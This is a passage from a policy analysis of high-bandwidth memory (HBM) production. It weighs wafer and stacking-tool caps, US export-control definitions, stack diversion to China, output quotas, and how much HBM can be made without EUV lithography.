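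A wafer limit restricts the total amount of HBM, but chip designers decide how many accelerators to divide it among. Patel and colleagues give 1,024 gigabytes of HBM4E for Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra. With the same number of gigabytes per wafer, the limit would allow enough memory for only about 316,000 Rubin Ultras a month. Designers could respond by putting less memory on each chip, so a government that wanted to limit computing power would have to keep monitoring how they used the HBM.

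This limit would free 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month compared with the capacity expected at the end of 2026. That would add roughly 5 to 11% to the wafers available for ordinary DRAM, if the makers had suitable designs and ran their lines at full capacity.

### Evidence that the steps can limit output

Micron's early difficulties suggest that TSV processing can hold back a company that already knows how to make DRAM. TrendForce expected Micron to manage only around 20,000 HBM wafers a month in 2024, about half what the industry had expected, and Asia Business Daily attributes this mainly to lack of experience with the TSV process. But by 2025 Micron had reached 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and it plans to more than double that in 2026. Other makers can expand quickly too. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* for the first quarter of 2026 describes them converting NAND (storage memory)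 factories and adding TSV capacity in Taiwan and South Korea. A stacking cap would therefore have to cover new tools from the start, since a year's delay could let makers add a great deal of capacity.

In spring 2025, SK hynix had a dispute with Hanmi, its only supplier of bonders since 2017. In March SK hynix ordered 12 bonders from a rival, Hanwha Semitech, for about $29.6 million, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers*. Hanmi had already sued Hanwha for patent infringement. As Wang recounts from Korean reports, Hanmi then raised its prices to SK hynix by 25 to 28%, began charging for maintenance that had been free, and withdrew its engineers from the company's HBM line at Icheon.

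SK hynix had few alternatives. Patel and colleagues say that the Hanwha machines had not arrived and that the bonders SK hynix had ordered from ASMPT did not work for its twelve-high HBM3E. They judged that without service, SK hynix would have to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks, and that Samsung and Micron could not have filled the gap quickly. The engineers came back before anyone could test that forecast. In *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix*, Tsai and Wang connect the engineers' return to a $30.7 million order for Hanmi's bonders.

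At the price of the Hanwha order, about $2.5 million a machine, that sum would buy about 12 bonders, which is very little equipment to have put the largest HBM supplier at risk. A government could presumably apply the same pressure through Hanmi, although it would have less time than with ASML. Patel and colleagues noted that ASMPT, Besi and others were rushing to improve their bonders for HBM, and SK hynix ordered from Hanwha to try to end its dependence on Hanmi. Meanwhile, Hanmi announced in February 2026 that it would add a service office near SK hynix's Cheongju plant to the one it has near Icheon, and it has a team of more than 50 specialists for its newest bonder, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Opens Cheongju Office*.

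### The American controls on TSV tools

The United States already restricts some stacking equipment, though only to keep it from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added two entries for TSV etchers to its control list in December 2024 (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024).

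Entry 3B001.c.4 covers the machines that cut the vias. An etcher falls under it if it meets three conditions together:

- it etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute;
- the depth of its holes varies by no more than 2% across the wafer;
- its holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

The Bureau chose the last figure because it believes vias in advanced packaging meet it and those in older processes do not. It considers the speed and evenness necessary for volume production. At 7 micrometres a minute, a 50-micrometre hole takes about seven minutes.

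Entry 3B001.c.3 covers the reveal etchers. They need at least two independent radio-frequency sources and two independent gas sources, a way to compensate for uneven grinding, and a detector that signals when the etch has reached the vias. The rule also covers many etchers made abroad with American technology or containing chips made with American tools, but it exempts exports from a list of countries that can impose their own controls.

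These definitions are useful to advocates of a stacking cap because they describe the machines by what they can do, in numbers an engineer can check. But they cover only two of the steps, and the changes to the control list add no entry for bonders. Other chips also need vias that meet the same thresholds. Nor did the rule stop production where the tools were already in place. CXMT had built up a large stock of them, according to Patel and colleagues.

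In January 2025 the Bureau added "more than 3000 through-silicon vias per die" to its criteria for advanced DRAM, alongside the size of the memory cell and a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The definition determines which Chinese factories come under wider limits on equipment and on help from Americans. SK hynix's HBM3 was an advanced product, but its density of 0.16 would have fallen below the threshold. The number of vias identifies HBM better than density does, because the vias reduce density.

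The Bureau's next large rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with finished AI chips and access to them through foreign data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it requires licences when chip factories and packaging companies transfer certain advanced chips whose designers lack approved or authorised status. Its new data-centre control leaves out the category for HBM stacks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

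Congress has also been considering the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a ban on sales of immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etchers, which etch at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment later removed the blanket ban on the etchers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would also have Washington press allies to require licences for servicing equipment at listed Chinese factories, and to normally refuse those licences. The Hanmi dispute suggests that such refusals could matter a good deal for stacking. In December 2026 Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s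 new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

### Counting wafers in and stacks out

Inspectors would begin with a register of tools. Toolmakers could report each TSV etcher, reveal etcher and bonder they had delivered, and inspectors could then find the machines and check their serial numbers. The register would be longer than one for EUV scanners and involve more suppliers in more countries. Wang relays reports that Micron alone ordered around 50 bonders from Hanmi in early 2025 and considered another 20 to 30 for later that year. A $2.5 million machine is also easier to hide, or to buy through an intermediary, than a scanner that costs over $300 million and arrives on several planes.

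The tools' logs record how much a factory actually made, whereas a register shows only how much it could make. Chip factories already track individual wafers from step to step, so an inspector could compare the number that entered the via etcher with the numbers that went through plating, grinding and the reveal etch. These numbers should match, apart from scrapped wafers. To hide wafers, a company would have to alter the records of several machines from different manufacturers, whose service engineers could read the counters during visits. Most of this would also help with the monitoring of HBM production that MIRI's treaty commentary suggests.

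Cheating would be easiest in the last comparison, between wafers in and stacks out. TrendForce cites a Korean report that Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from around 60% to nearly 80% in six months. A company that reached 80% and declared 60% could divert a quarter of its output without any discrepancy in its wafer count. Inspectors would need the test results for each wafer, and would have to see the failed dies or witness their destruction. A limit on wafers alone would avoid this problem, but output would grow with every improvement in yield or density, and governments would have to lower the limit to keep up.

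American export rules contain a precedent for counting HBM later in the chain. An exception in the December 2024 rule lets some exporters send HBM stacks to a packaging site if the finished packages come back to them. The exporter must check that the packages contain as many stacks as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, it must resolve the discrepancy before it ships anything further to the companies involved. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to the Bureau of Industry and Security within 60 days of identifying it. The January 2025 rule also relied on packaging companies, accepting statements from approved ones on whether a package contained HBM. A 1% tolerance is realistic for finished stacks, which can be counted one by one, but would be far too strict for a factory that loses a fifth or more of its dies during production.

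## The case for controlling finished HBM stacks

A stack control sets rules for making, selling or moving finished HBM stacks. It doesn't restrict how makers print, etch or bond chips before the final test. Inspectors can count finished stacks and recognize them because they have far more data connections than any phone or PC memory, so nobody has to predict what a wafer will become.

### Few makers, few buyers

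HBM is easy to regulate as a product partly because so few companies handle it. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce 97% of HBM wafers, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), an article in the magazine AI Frontiers. The buyers are nearly as concentrated. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to account for most HBM demand in 2027, followed by Broadcom, which helps Google and Meta make their own AI chips. Amazon buys its HBM directly from the makers. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula, so these buyers already have good reason to keep track of every stack.

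They also point out that makers produce HBM separately from the processor, and that a packaging company joins the two later. Until then, the stack is a separate product with a seller, a buyer and a shipping record.

In its treaty commentary, MIRI argues that inspectors could currently identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could then largely ignore phone chips, even where they share some processes with AI chips. MIRI describes these criteria as a snapshot, since chip designs will change.

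American regulators have also used HBM to help identify AI chips. Under its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip. An approved packaging company could overcome that presumption by attesting that the package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers without approved or authorised status, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

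### The American definition

The United States has had a working legal definition of HBM since December 2024, when BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added entry 3A090.c to the country's export control list. The entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area or, if the stack is inside a package, the package's bandwidth divided by the package's area.

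DRAM that exceeds the threshold counts as HBM whatever the product is called, even if it does not follow the standards of JEDEC, the industry body for memory. The entry still covers a stack whose base die only connects it to a processor. HBM that shares a package with logic is excluded if the package's main function is processing.

BIS limited bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area, rather than total bandwidth because a designer could get around a limit on total bandwidth by replacing one large stack with several small ones at little extra cost. A smaller stack has less area as well as less bandwidth, so this substitution doesn't avoid a density limit. BIS said that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

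A company needs a licence to send these stacks to Macau, to China or any other country under an American arms embargo, or to a company headquartered in one of these places that operates elsewhere. The requirement can also apply to Korean stacks made with American technology or tools. BIS presumes it will approve applications for deliveries to these places if the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent are both elsewhere, and that it will refuse all others.

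BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some less advanced stacks to be exported without a licence. It covers only stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and only exporters headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country can use it. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, not through a distributor, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging site.

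If the packaging site's owner has American or allied headquarters, the site confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the named designer. Any other site must return the finished packages to the exporter for the count and the 1% rule described above. In both cases, the finished chips must generally stay below the thresholds for controlled AI chips. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, introduced a separate code in American export filings for shipments under the exception, so customs data can show them separately.

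Later amendments have mostly dealt with other things. BIS restated the entry in January 2025 with the same threshold. A month later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) corrected 3A090. In April 2026, BIS moved a deadline for chip designers (BIS, 2026). None of the main changes that National Law Review lists for the November 2026 rule concerns the HBM threshold. A temporary general licence, which BIS set to expire for HBM on 31 December 2026, lets eligible companies send stacks through restricted countries for products intended for use elsewhere. It also allows HBM in ordinary consumer electronics for use anywhere.

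### How far HBM is from other memory

The threshold is useful only if ordinary memory stays well below it. The table applies the formula to typical bandwidths and package sizes. Sizes vary between makers, and the HBM4 area is an assumption.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 2,560 | 140 | 18 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,180 | 121 | 9.8 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
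| *Threshold of 3A090.c* | | | *2* |
| GDDR7 package (graphics cards) | 128 | 168 | 0.76 |
| LPDDR5X package (phones) | 68 | 174 | 0.39 |
| DDR5 package (PCs and servers) | 6.4 | 83 | 0.08 |

HBM3E has about 13 times the density of GDDR7, the closest ordinary memory, and about 25 times that of LPDDR5X. Errors of 10 or 20% in the areas hardly matter, because an HBM3E stack would have to cover 590 square millimetres, nearly five times its real size, to fall to the threshold. Faster graphics memory won't close the gap soon, since GDDR7 would reach a density of only 1.1 even at 48 billion transfers a second, the top speed envisaged in its standard.

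The result also does not depend on how much empty space surrounds the silicon. Choe (2025), in a presentation for TechInsights, gives an area of 36.68 square millimetres for a 16-gigabit LPDDR5X die. With 16 data wires at 8.5 billion transfers a second, the die carries 17 gigabytes a second, so even the bare silicon reaches only 0.46 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

The margin is much smaller for old HBM. HBM2 exceeds the threshold by only 40%, and at this speed it also qualifies for the exception for memory below 3.3. A government could raise the threshold to 5 to leave more room for graphics memory, but the control would then no longer cover HBM2. That would matter for CXMT, whose first HBM product was HBM2.

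The instruction to use the package's area creates a different problem. Read literally, it would let a company put one HBM3E stack in a package 25 millimetres square and declare a density of 1.9. The buyer could then take the stack out. A global rule should measure the stack itself, whatever surrounds it. (Memory that designers build from the start to fall below the threshold is a harder case, and belongs with the question of whether AI chips can do without HBM.)

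### Recognising HBM dies before stacking

Inspectors would have an easier job if they could also recognise HBM dies before stacking. One of the tests in BIS's definition of advanced DRAM would let them do this, although BIS did not write the definition for this purpose.

The December 2024 version covered DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken these numbers from an industry roadmap's theoretical model of DRAM with an 18-nanometre half-pitch, but real DRAM of that generation had larger cells and lower density. BIS therefore changed the thresholds to 0.0026 and 0.20 in January 2025 to cover more chips, when it also added the 3,000-TSV test. A chip is covered if it meets any one of the three criteria.

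Cell area can't separate HBM from ordinary DRAM, because a maker that uses one process for both gives them essentially the same cell. A density threshold fails on single dies because the ordinary DRAM is denser than the HBM. The LPDDR5X die that Choe measured has 0.44 gigabits per square millimetre, more than twice the threshold, while SK hynix's HBM3 die has 0.16 and falls below it. The finished HBM3 stack passes the threshold because the rule divides the whole stack's capacity by its footprint, and eight layers at 0.16 give about 1.3. The test works only after stacking, so it doesn't help an inspector who is looking at loose dies.

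The TSV count does help distinguish HBM from ordinary DRAM. Most ordinary DRAM dies have no TSVs, and those that do, such as the stacked dies in some server modules, need fewer than HBM because they have far fewer data connections. An HBM3E die needs TSVs for more than a thousand data wires and many more for power. BIS does not explain why it chose 3,000, but that number plausibly falls between the counts for the two groups.

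An inspector could count the vias once per mask instead of on every die, because the mask for the via layer fixes their number and position. The inspector would then need to check that the factory used the declared mask. The reveal etch exposes the ends of the vias on the back of the wafer, so the inspector could use a microscope to compare a few dies with the mask. This requires much less access to a maker's secrets than examining the whole circuit, though makers do consider the layout of their vias valuable.

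Top dies would pass as ordinary memory because they have no vias, but this matters little because a maker can't build a stack out of top dies alone. A maker could also redesign its HBM to use 2,999 vias, just under the threshold. This would probably worsen power delivery, a problem SK hynix solved by adding vias. A government could respond by lowering the threshold, as long as it stayed above the count for server modules.

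### Stacks that leave inside a chip

The American control has a gap. Once a company mounts HBM beside a processor, entry 3A090.c no longer applies, and whether the chip is controlled depends mainly on its computing power. One of the main thresholds corresponds to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A company could therefore ship a package with plenty of HBM and a very weak processor to China without triggering either control.

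Companies seem to have exploited this quickly. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025, so that buyers in China could easily remove it. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that banned HBM was still reaching China through a network involving CoAsia Electronics, Faraday and SPIL, and that buyers melted the solder to recover the stacks.

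Grunewald and Akula report that SemiAnalysis later judged the breach contained because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal. That is decent evidence about those companies, but it does little to rule out diversion by others. Grunewald and Akula think similar diversion is likely, given how much better Western HBM is than what China can make. They want BIS to warn chipmakers and packaging companies about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove, and Congress to pay whistleblowers.

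A more direct fix would be to regulate the memory inside the package too. BIS has begun to measure that memory for a different purpose. In January, BIS (2026) moved some AI chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, provided they stay below a limit on computing power and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of total DRAM bandwidth. It lists Nvidia's H200, which carries six HBM3E stacks, as an example of a chip that qualifies. A Chinese company may therefore get a licence for six stacks attached to an H200, while BIS would presumably refuse it one loose stack. If a similar bandwidth test applied to every package, memory attached to a weak processor would no longer escape control.

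Diversion would also undermine a limit on world output less than it undermines an export ban. If governments count each stack when it leaves the maker, removing it from a processor later does not change the total, although the stack may end up with someone who was not supposed to have it.

Stockpiling is a separate failure, and a larger one by volume. Grunewald and Akula report that Chinese companies acquired 7 million Samsung stacks in the month between the announcement of the 2024 control and its implementation, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already bought. At eight stacks per chip, the total is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. They conclude that governments should give as little notice as possible. Short notice would be difficult for an international quota, because several countries would have to negotiate it in public or at least among many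 people. For such an agreement, counting existing stocks against each buyer's later allowance would work better.

### From an export ban to a world limit

Entry 3A090.c restricts where HBM stacks can go but doesn't limit how many are made. SK hynix needs no licence under it to ship HBM to Taiwan for Nvidia's chips. While HBM is scarce, another buyer will usually take a stack that China can't buy, so the control may slow Chinese AI without reducing the world's supply of accelerators.

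To limit world output, governments would need to give each maker a production quota. The unit matters. A quota of 9 million stacks a month, which is about what the 300,000-wafer limit worked out earlier would allow, lets through more than twice as much bandwidth if makers switch from HBM3E to HBM4. A quota based on bandwidth would adjust by itself:

9 million HBM3E stacks × 1.18 terabytes a second = 10.6 million terabytes a second.

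10.6 million ÷ 2.56 = about 4.1 million HBM4 stacks.

Makers could still add layers to increase capacity at the same bandwidth, so the quota would also have to count gigabytes. Unlike a limit on TSV wafers, the quota would not loosen when yields improved. A maker that got more good dies from each wafer would reach its quota with fewer wafers and have more left for DDR5 or phone memory.

Each stack would also need a serial number that survives packaging. The HBM standard already provides for an electronic code that identifies the maker, the production date and the individual stack. As with a stacking cap, inspectors would have to watch the final test and the destruction of rejects.

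Buyers would then keep accounts of their stacks. The stacks that Nvidia received in a quarter should equal those in the chips it shipped, plus those in storage and those it lost in packaging. The licence exception requires similar accounting on a smaller scale, but its 1% tolerance would be too generous for the whole industry. One percent of 9 million stacks is 90,000, enough for 11,250 eight-stack accelerators every month. The accounts would also have to follow chips after sale, because a GPU that fails from one bad stack may still carry several good ones. Patel and colleagues note that HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failures in data centres.

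China would have to take part, or the quota would cover only its competitors. Grunewald and Akula estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that Chinese makers could produce 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Their arithmetic (eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield) works only if a "die" means a finished stack. If it meant a single layer of an eight-high stack, the same output would supply about 77,000 chips. A treaty that didn't define the term would leave the size of the quota ambiguous by a factor of eight.

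The most serious objection to controlling only finished stacks is that, if the agreement collapsed, a country that withdrew could start stacking HBM dies at once. Makers would still have their TSV lines and bonders, perhaps temporarily idle or busy with other products, and the quota would not stop them from storing finished HBM dies. MIRI's reason for treating equipment more strictly than chips applies here too. It favours adding either a limit on stored HBM dies, identified by their TSV count, or a cap on stacking tools.

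## How much HBM can be made without EUV

Micron makes HBM4 for Nvidia without using EUV on the memory dies, so even a complete ban on EUV exposures would leave some of the best HBM in production. It would stop most of Micron's ordinary DRAM, which has moved to a newer node that needs EUV. How much this weakens the case for a blunt cap depends on whether other makers could also produce such HBM without EUV on the memory dies, and on how long Micron will continue to do so.

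### Which generations of HBM use EUV

Micron adopted EUV later than Samsung and SK hynix. Its last DUV-only node was 1-beta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Unveils 1β (1-beta) DRAM Process Node, LPDDR5X-8500 Memory*. It introduced EUV at the next node, 1-gamma, according to Micron's technical brief *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM*.

Micron has kept its HBM on the older 1-beta node. It announced HBM3E on that node in 2023 and used it again for its HBM4 samples (Micron, 2025). Hsiao's *Micron's HBM4 production set on 1-beta process* reported in December 2025 that volume production would use it too. Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026) reports that shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform began in the first quarter of 2026, with each stack delivering more than 2.8 terabytes a second. That is about the speed Nvidia had asked for.

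| Maker | HBM3E | HBM4 | HBM4E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 1b: EUV, fewer than 6 layers | 1b: EUV, fewer than 6 layers | 1c (expected): about 6 EUV layers |
| Samsung | 1a: 5 EUV layers | 1c: several EUV layers | 1c (expected): several EUV layers |
| Micron | 1-beta: no EUV | 1-beta: no EUV | 1-gamma: at least 1 EUV layer |

*DRAM node and EUV layers for the memory dies.*

The nodes are better documented than their EUV layer counts. In 2021, Samsung announced five EUV layers for its 1a node. SK hynix's 1c reportedly uses six, according to a ZDNet Korea report relayed in Zuhair's *SK Hynix Reportedly Ramps 1c DRAM to Six EUV Layers*. Press reports put Micron's 1-gamma at one EUV layer.

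Zuhair also expects SK hynix to use 1c for HBM4, which conflicts with the table. TrendForce reported in June 2025 that SK hynix and Micron had both built their HBM4 on the older 1b node, while Samsung was relying on 1c to catch up. TrendForce's account is more reliable because it describes samples that already existed.

Using EUV does not seem to determine which companies make good HBM. Samsung has used EUV in DRAM for longer than either rival, yet in 2025 Patel and colleagues judged its HBM yields worse than theirs. Micron never sold standard HBM3 but overtook Samsung with HBM3E, which Patel and colleagues attribute to Micron's work on TSVs and on the network that carries power up the stack. Smaller memory cells make a die denser and usually more efficient, but a stack's bandwidth depends on the number and speed of its data wires.

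Samsung's 4-nanometre base die needs EUV even though it stores no data, and Micron expects HBM4E base dies to need more advanced logic processes too. This adds little to the EUV needed for HBM, because each stack has only one base die and a single wafer supplies base dies for hundreds of stacks.

Micron's ordinary DRAM depends on EUV much more than its HBM does. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra told investors in December 2025 that 1-gamma, which uses EUV, would supply most of the company's DRAM bits in the second half of 2026, according to a MarketBeat transcript (2025). A ban on EUV in late 2026 would therefore have cut off more than half of Micron's DRAM bits without affecting its HBM4 dies.

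### How DUV prints a layer that EUV could print

A single DUV exposure has a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres at best, so its finest lines repeat every 80 nanometres. Makers get finer lines by multiple patterning. The version that suits memory best is self-aligned double patterning:

1. A DUV scanner prints temporary lines that repeat every 80 nanometres, and an etcher trims each to a width of 20.
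2. A deposition tool coats everything with a film 20 nanometres thick.
3. An etcher removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain where each line stood.

The spacers repeat every 40 nanometres, so the half-pitch is now 20. If the factory uses them to shape a second set of temporary lines and repeats the process, the half-pitch falls to 10. This is slightly finer than the 11 to 12 nanometres of a single EUV exposure, so Micron could reach 1-beta with older scanners.

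Spacers can only form regular patterns. This suits the memory cells, which sit in a repeating grid, and a factory can make the capacitor holes by crossing two sets of lines. But the factory needs further exposures to cut the lines where they should end. The amplifiers at the edge of the grid are less regular, so they are harder to print this way.

Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If a temporary line is 21 nanometres wide instead of 20, it leaves a gap of 21 nanometres where it stood and a gap of 80 − 21 − 2 × 20 = 19 beside it, so a one-nanometre error in the line makes neighbouring gaps differ by two. The cuts must also land on lines from an earlier exposure, which becomes harder as the lines get closer together.

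Patterning a layer with EUV takes four basic steps: coating, exposure, development and etching. Doing it with DUV, using two rounds of spacers and two cuts, takes about twenty, or 16 more. Neither count includes cleaning or measurement. Moving six layers back to DUV would therefore add 6 × 16 = 96 steps per wafer. If the whole process had 1,000 steps and the cleanroom had no space for more tools, output would fall to 1 ÷ 1.096, or about 91% of its former level. This probably overestimates the loss, because many EUV layers replace something simpler than two rounds of spacers.

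Etchers and deposition tools would do most of the extra work. The newest DUV scanners can expose nearly 300 wafers an hour, so the three exposures in this example take about 36 seconds of scanner time per wafer. One EUV exposure takes 48 seconds at the 75 wafers an hour that Dylan Patel assumes. A memory maker under an EUV cap would therefore need floor space and etchers at least as urgently as DUV scanners, and memory makers were already short of cleanroom space in 2026.

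### What Micron gave up by waiting

Micron has run the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. While learning to use EUV, it replaced some DUV steps on 1-alpha and 1-beta with EUV ones. Mehrotra then reported equivalent yield and quality with and without EUV on both nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron is the last memory maker to join the EUV party*. This is good evidence that DUV need not lower yields at 1-beta. It is weaker evidence for 1c, where the patterns are finer. It is also weaker evidence for a company that has to rebuild its DUV process quickly, because Micron had years of practice with multiple patterning and had designed both nodes around it.

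Micron's reported density gains show no sudden jump at 1-gamma, the node where it introduced EUV. Micron reports a 28% improvement in bit density for 1-alpha, which used multiple patterning, and Tom's Hardware reported a 35% gain for 1-beta, also without EUV. For 1-gamma, Micron (2025) claims more than 30% more bits per wafer, which it credits to design changes and other process improvements as well as EUV. Micron might have struggled to get the same gain from DUV at 1-gamma, since each shrink is harder than the last, but it hasn't published a comparison of the two methods at that node.

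If a cap forced Micron to build its next HBM, HBM4E, on 1-beta instead of 1-gamma, and 1-gamma held 30% more bits per wafer, Micron could lose up to about 23% of the bits on each wafer (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). The loss would probably be smaller, because TSVs take up part of the die and do not shrink with the memory cells.

### CXMT and Huawei's suppliers

China's CXMT makes all its memory without EUV because the Dutch export ban keeps it from buying the scanners. In 2026 it made most of its DRAM at roughly the 1y node and was increasing production at 1z. These nodes are good enough for a large business in ordinary memory. CXMT's revenue from servers passed its revenue from mobile devices for the first time in 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026).

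CXMT's HBM is further behind. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues dated mass production of its eight-high HBM2 to the first half of that year. SK hynix was by then selling HBM3E, which is three versions later, after HBM2E and HBM3. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of 2025, which would mean about 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

CXMT's actual output and yields are much less certain. Grunewald and Akula's estimate for all Chinese makers in 2026 is 7 million stacks, or 4.9 million good ones at the 70% yield they assume. If CXMT made all of them with 40,000 to 50,000 TSV wafers a month:

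4.9 million ÷ 12 = about 408,000 good stacks a month, or 8 to 10 per wafer.

A maker that got 371 good dies from a wafer, as in the earlier HBM4 example, and lost 1% of stacks at each bond could build about 43 eight-high stacks from that wafer, or 49 if the top dies came from other wafers. The difference in products can hardly explain so large a gap. CXMT may have installed much less TSV capacity than Patel and colleagues expected, it may have left most of that capacity idle, or few of its dies may have worked. The two estimates may also be incompatible, so the gap is only a reason to doubt that CXMT turns TSV capacity into HBM efficiently.

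Lithography is a poor explanation for CXMT's delay in HBM. SK hynix built its HBM3 on 1z and did not introduce EUV until 1a, so a lack of EUV would not have stopped CXMT from making HBM3 on the node it was already bringing into production. Micron's 1-beta shows that DUV can reach two nodes beyond 1z, but Micron could buy any tools it wanted, while American export controls restrict what CXMT can buy.

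That leaves the TSVs, the bonding and the design of the die as possible causes. Patel and colleagues describe a stockpile of tools that makes a lack of equipment less likely, at least for the capacity CXMT had planned. Inexperience seems a better explanation, since Micron already made excellent DRAM when its first attempts to expand HBM also fell short. CXMT may also have had a commercial reason, because ordinary DRAM became so profitable in 2026 that even SK hynix moved capacity away from HBM4.

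Huawei has been building a separate supply of HBM. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, produces the wafers and SJSemi packages them. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that the two companies were producing at research scale and planned to expand over the following years. Both are on the US Entity List, which restricts their purchases of equipment with American content. The US has penalised the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries for selling SJSemi more than $17 million of chips without a licence.

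XMC started with different strengths from CXMT. XMC and its affiliate YMTC, which makes storage memory, have long experience of bonding finished wafers together, but neither had made DRAM in volume. XMC's slow start suggests that making HBM requires a mature DRAM process as well as skill in stacking, even if it doesn't require EUV. YMTC now plans to devote half of a new Wuhan factory to DRAM for HBM from 2027.

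CXMT makes both DDR5 and HBM on DUV lines. It sells DDR5 for servers but is struggling to catch up in HBM, which is better explained by a limit in the steps specific to HBM than by a limit in lithography. The Chinese case is only a rough test, though, because the same companies face limits on several kinds of equipment at once.

### Later nodes will use more EUV

Micron's exception is due to narrow in 2027. Micron is developing HBM4E on 1-gamma for production that year, according to Converge Digest. S&P Global reports that the first version will follow the JEDEC standard and that customised versions for particular buyers will come later. HBM5 is to use the node after 1-gamma, 1-delta, which Micron plans to put into volume production in the second half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*.

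SK hynix is also increasing its use of EUV. Garg (2026) reports in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* that the company plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment from ASML by the end of 2027. At Patel's prices of $300 million to $400 million per scanner, that would buy 20 to 27 scanners. If each scanner makes 591,000 passes a year and each wafer needs six passes, they could print 164,000 to 222,000 wafers a month, about equal to SK hynix's entire HBM capacity in late 2026.

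DRAM makers also plan to adopt High-NA EUV scanners, whose larger numerical aperture of 0.55 lets them print a half-pitch of about 7 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung and SK hynix plan to adopt them in 2028 and that Micron is unlikely to follow before 2030. High-NA could reduce the number of EUV passes where one exposure replaces two, but it would also make DRAM production depend on an even scarcer machine.

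### Getting more bits from each exposure

A more compact memory cell could increase the number of cells per wafer without finer lithography. Engineers describe a cell's area in terms of F, the smallest feature a process can print. Today's cells take up 6F², and a more compact design would take up 4F². At the same F, a wafer could in principle hold 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times as many cells. That is worth roughly one and a half nodes at the usual gain of about 30% per node.

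This would appeal to a company without EUV. CXMT plans to introduce a DDR5 server module with 4F² cells and hybrid bonding in 2026, according to IT之家's *美光认为 4F² DRAM 内存无可行扩展路径* (2026).

Micron has decided against 4F² DRAM. Its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, argued to analysts on 21 October 2026 that the spacing of the capacitors sets the density of DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*. The transistors have to fit beneath the capacitors, so shrinking the transistors alone doesn't increase density. DeBoer accepts that makers can build 4F² cells on nodes a few generations old, at greater cost and complexity, but he sees fundamental obstacles beyond today's nodes.

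Other companies disagree. SK hynix presented a 4F² cell in June 2026 as a way past the limits of conventional DRAM, according to Hardwareluxx's *Micron zu 4F²-Zellen, neuer 1δ-Fertigung und Nutzung von High-NA EUV*. TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) treats the design as central to the next stage of DRAM. Samsung's position is unclear. Tom's Hardware still lists 4F² on Samsung's roadmap, while IT之家 relays a report that Samsung has dropped the design from its first node below 10 nanometres. DeBoer's objection matters least for CXMT, because CXMT uses the older nodes where he considers 4F² feasible.

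Micron is betting instead on 3D DRAM, which stacks many layers of cells on one wafer. When flash memory makers made a similar change, they could use coarser patterns because stacking the cells increased density. If 3D DRAM works the same way, a factory would print a pattern once and etch it through many layers of cells.

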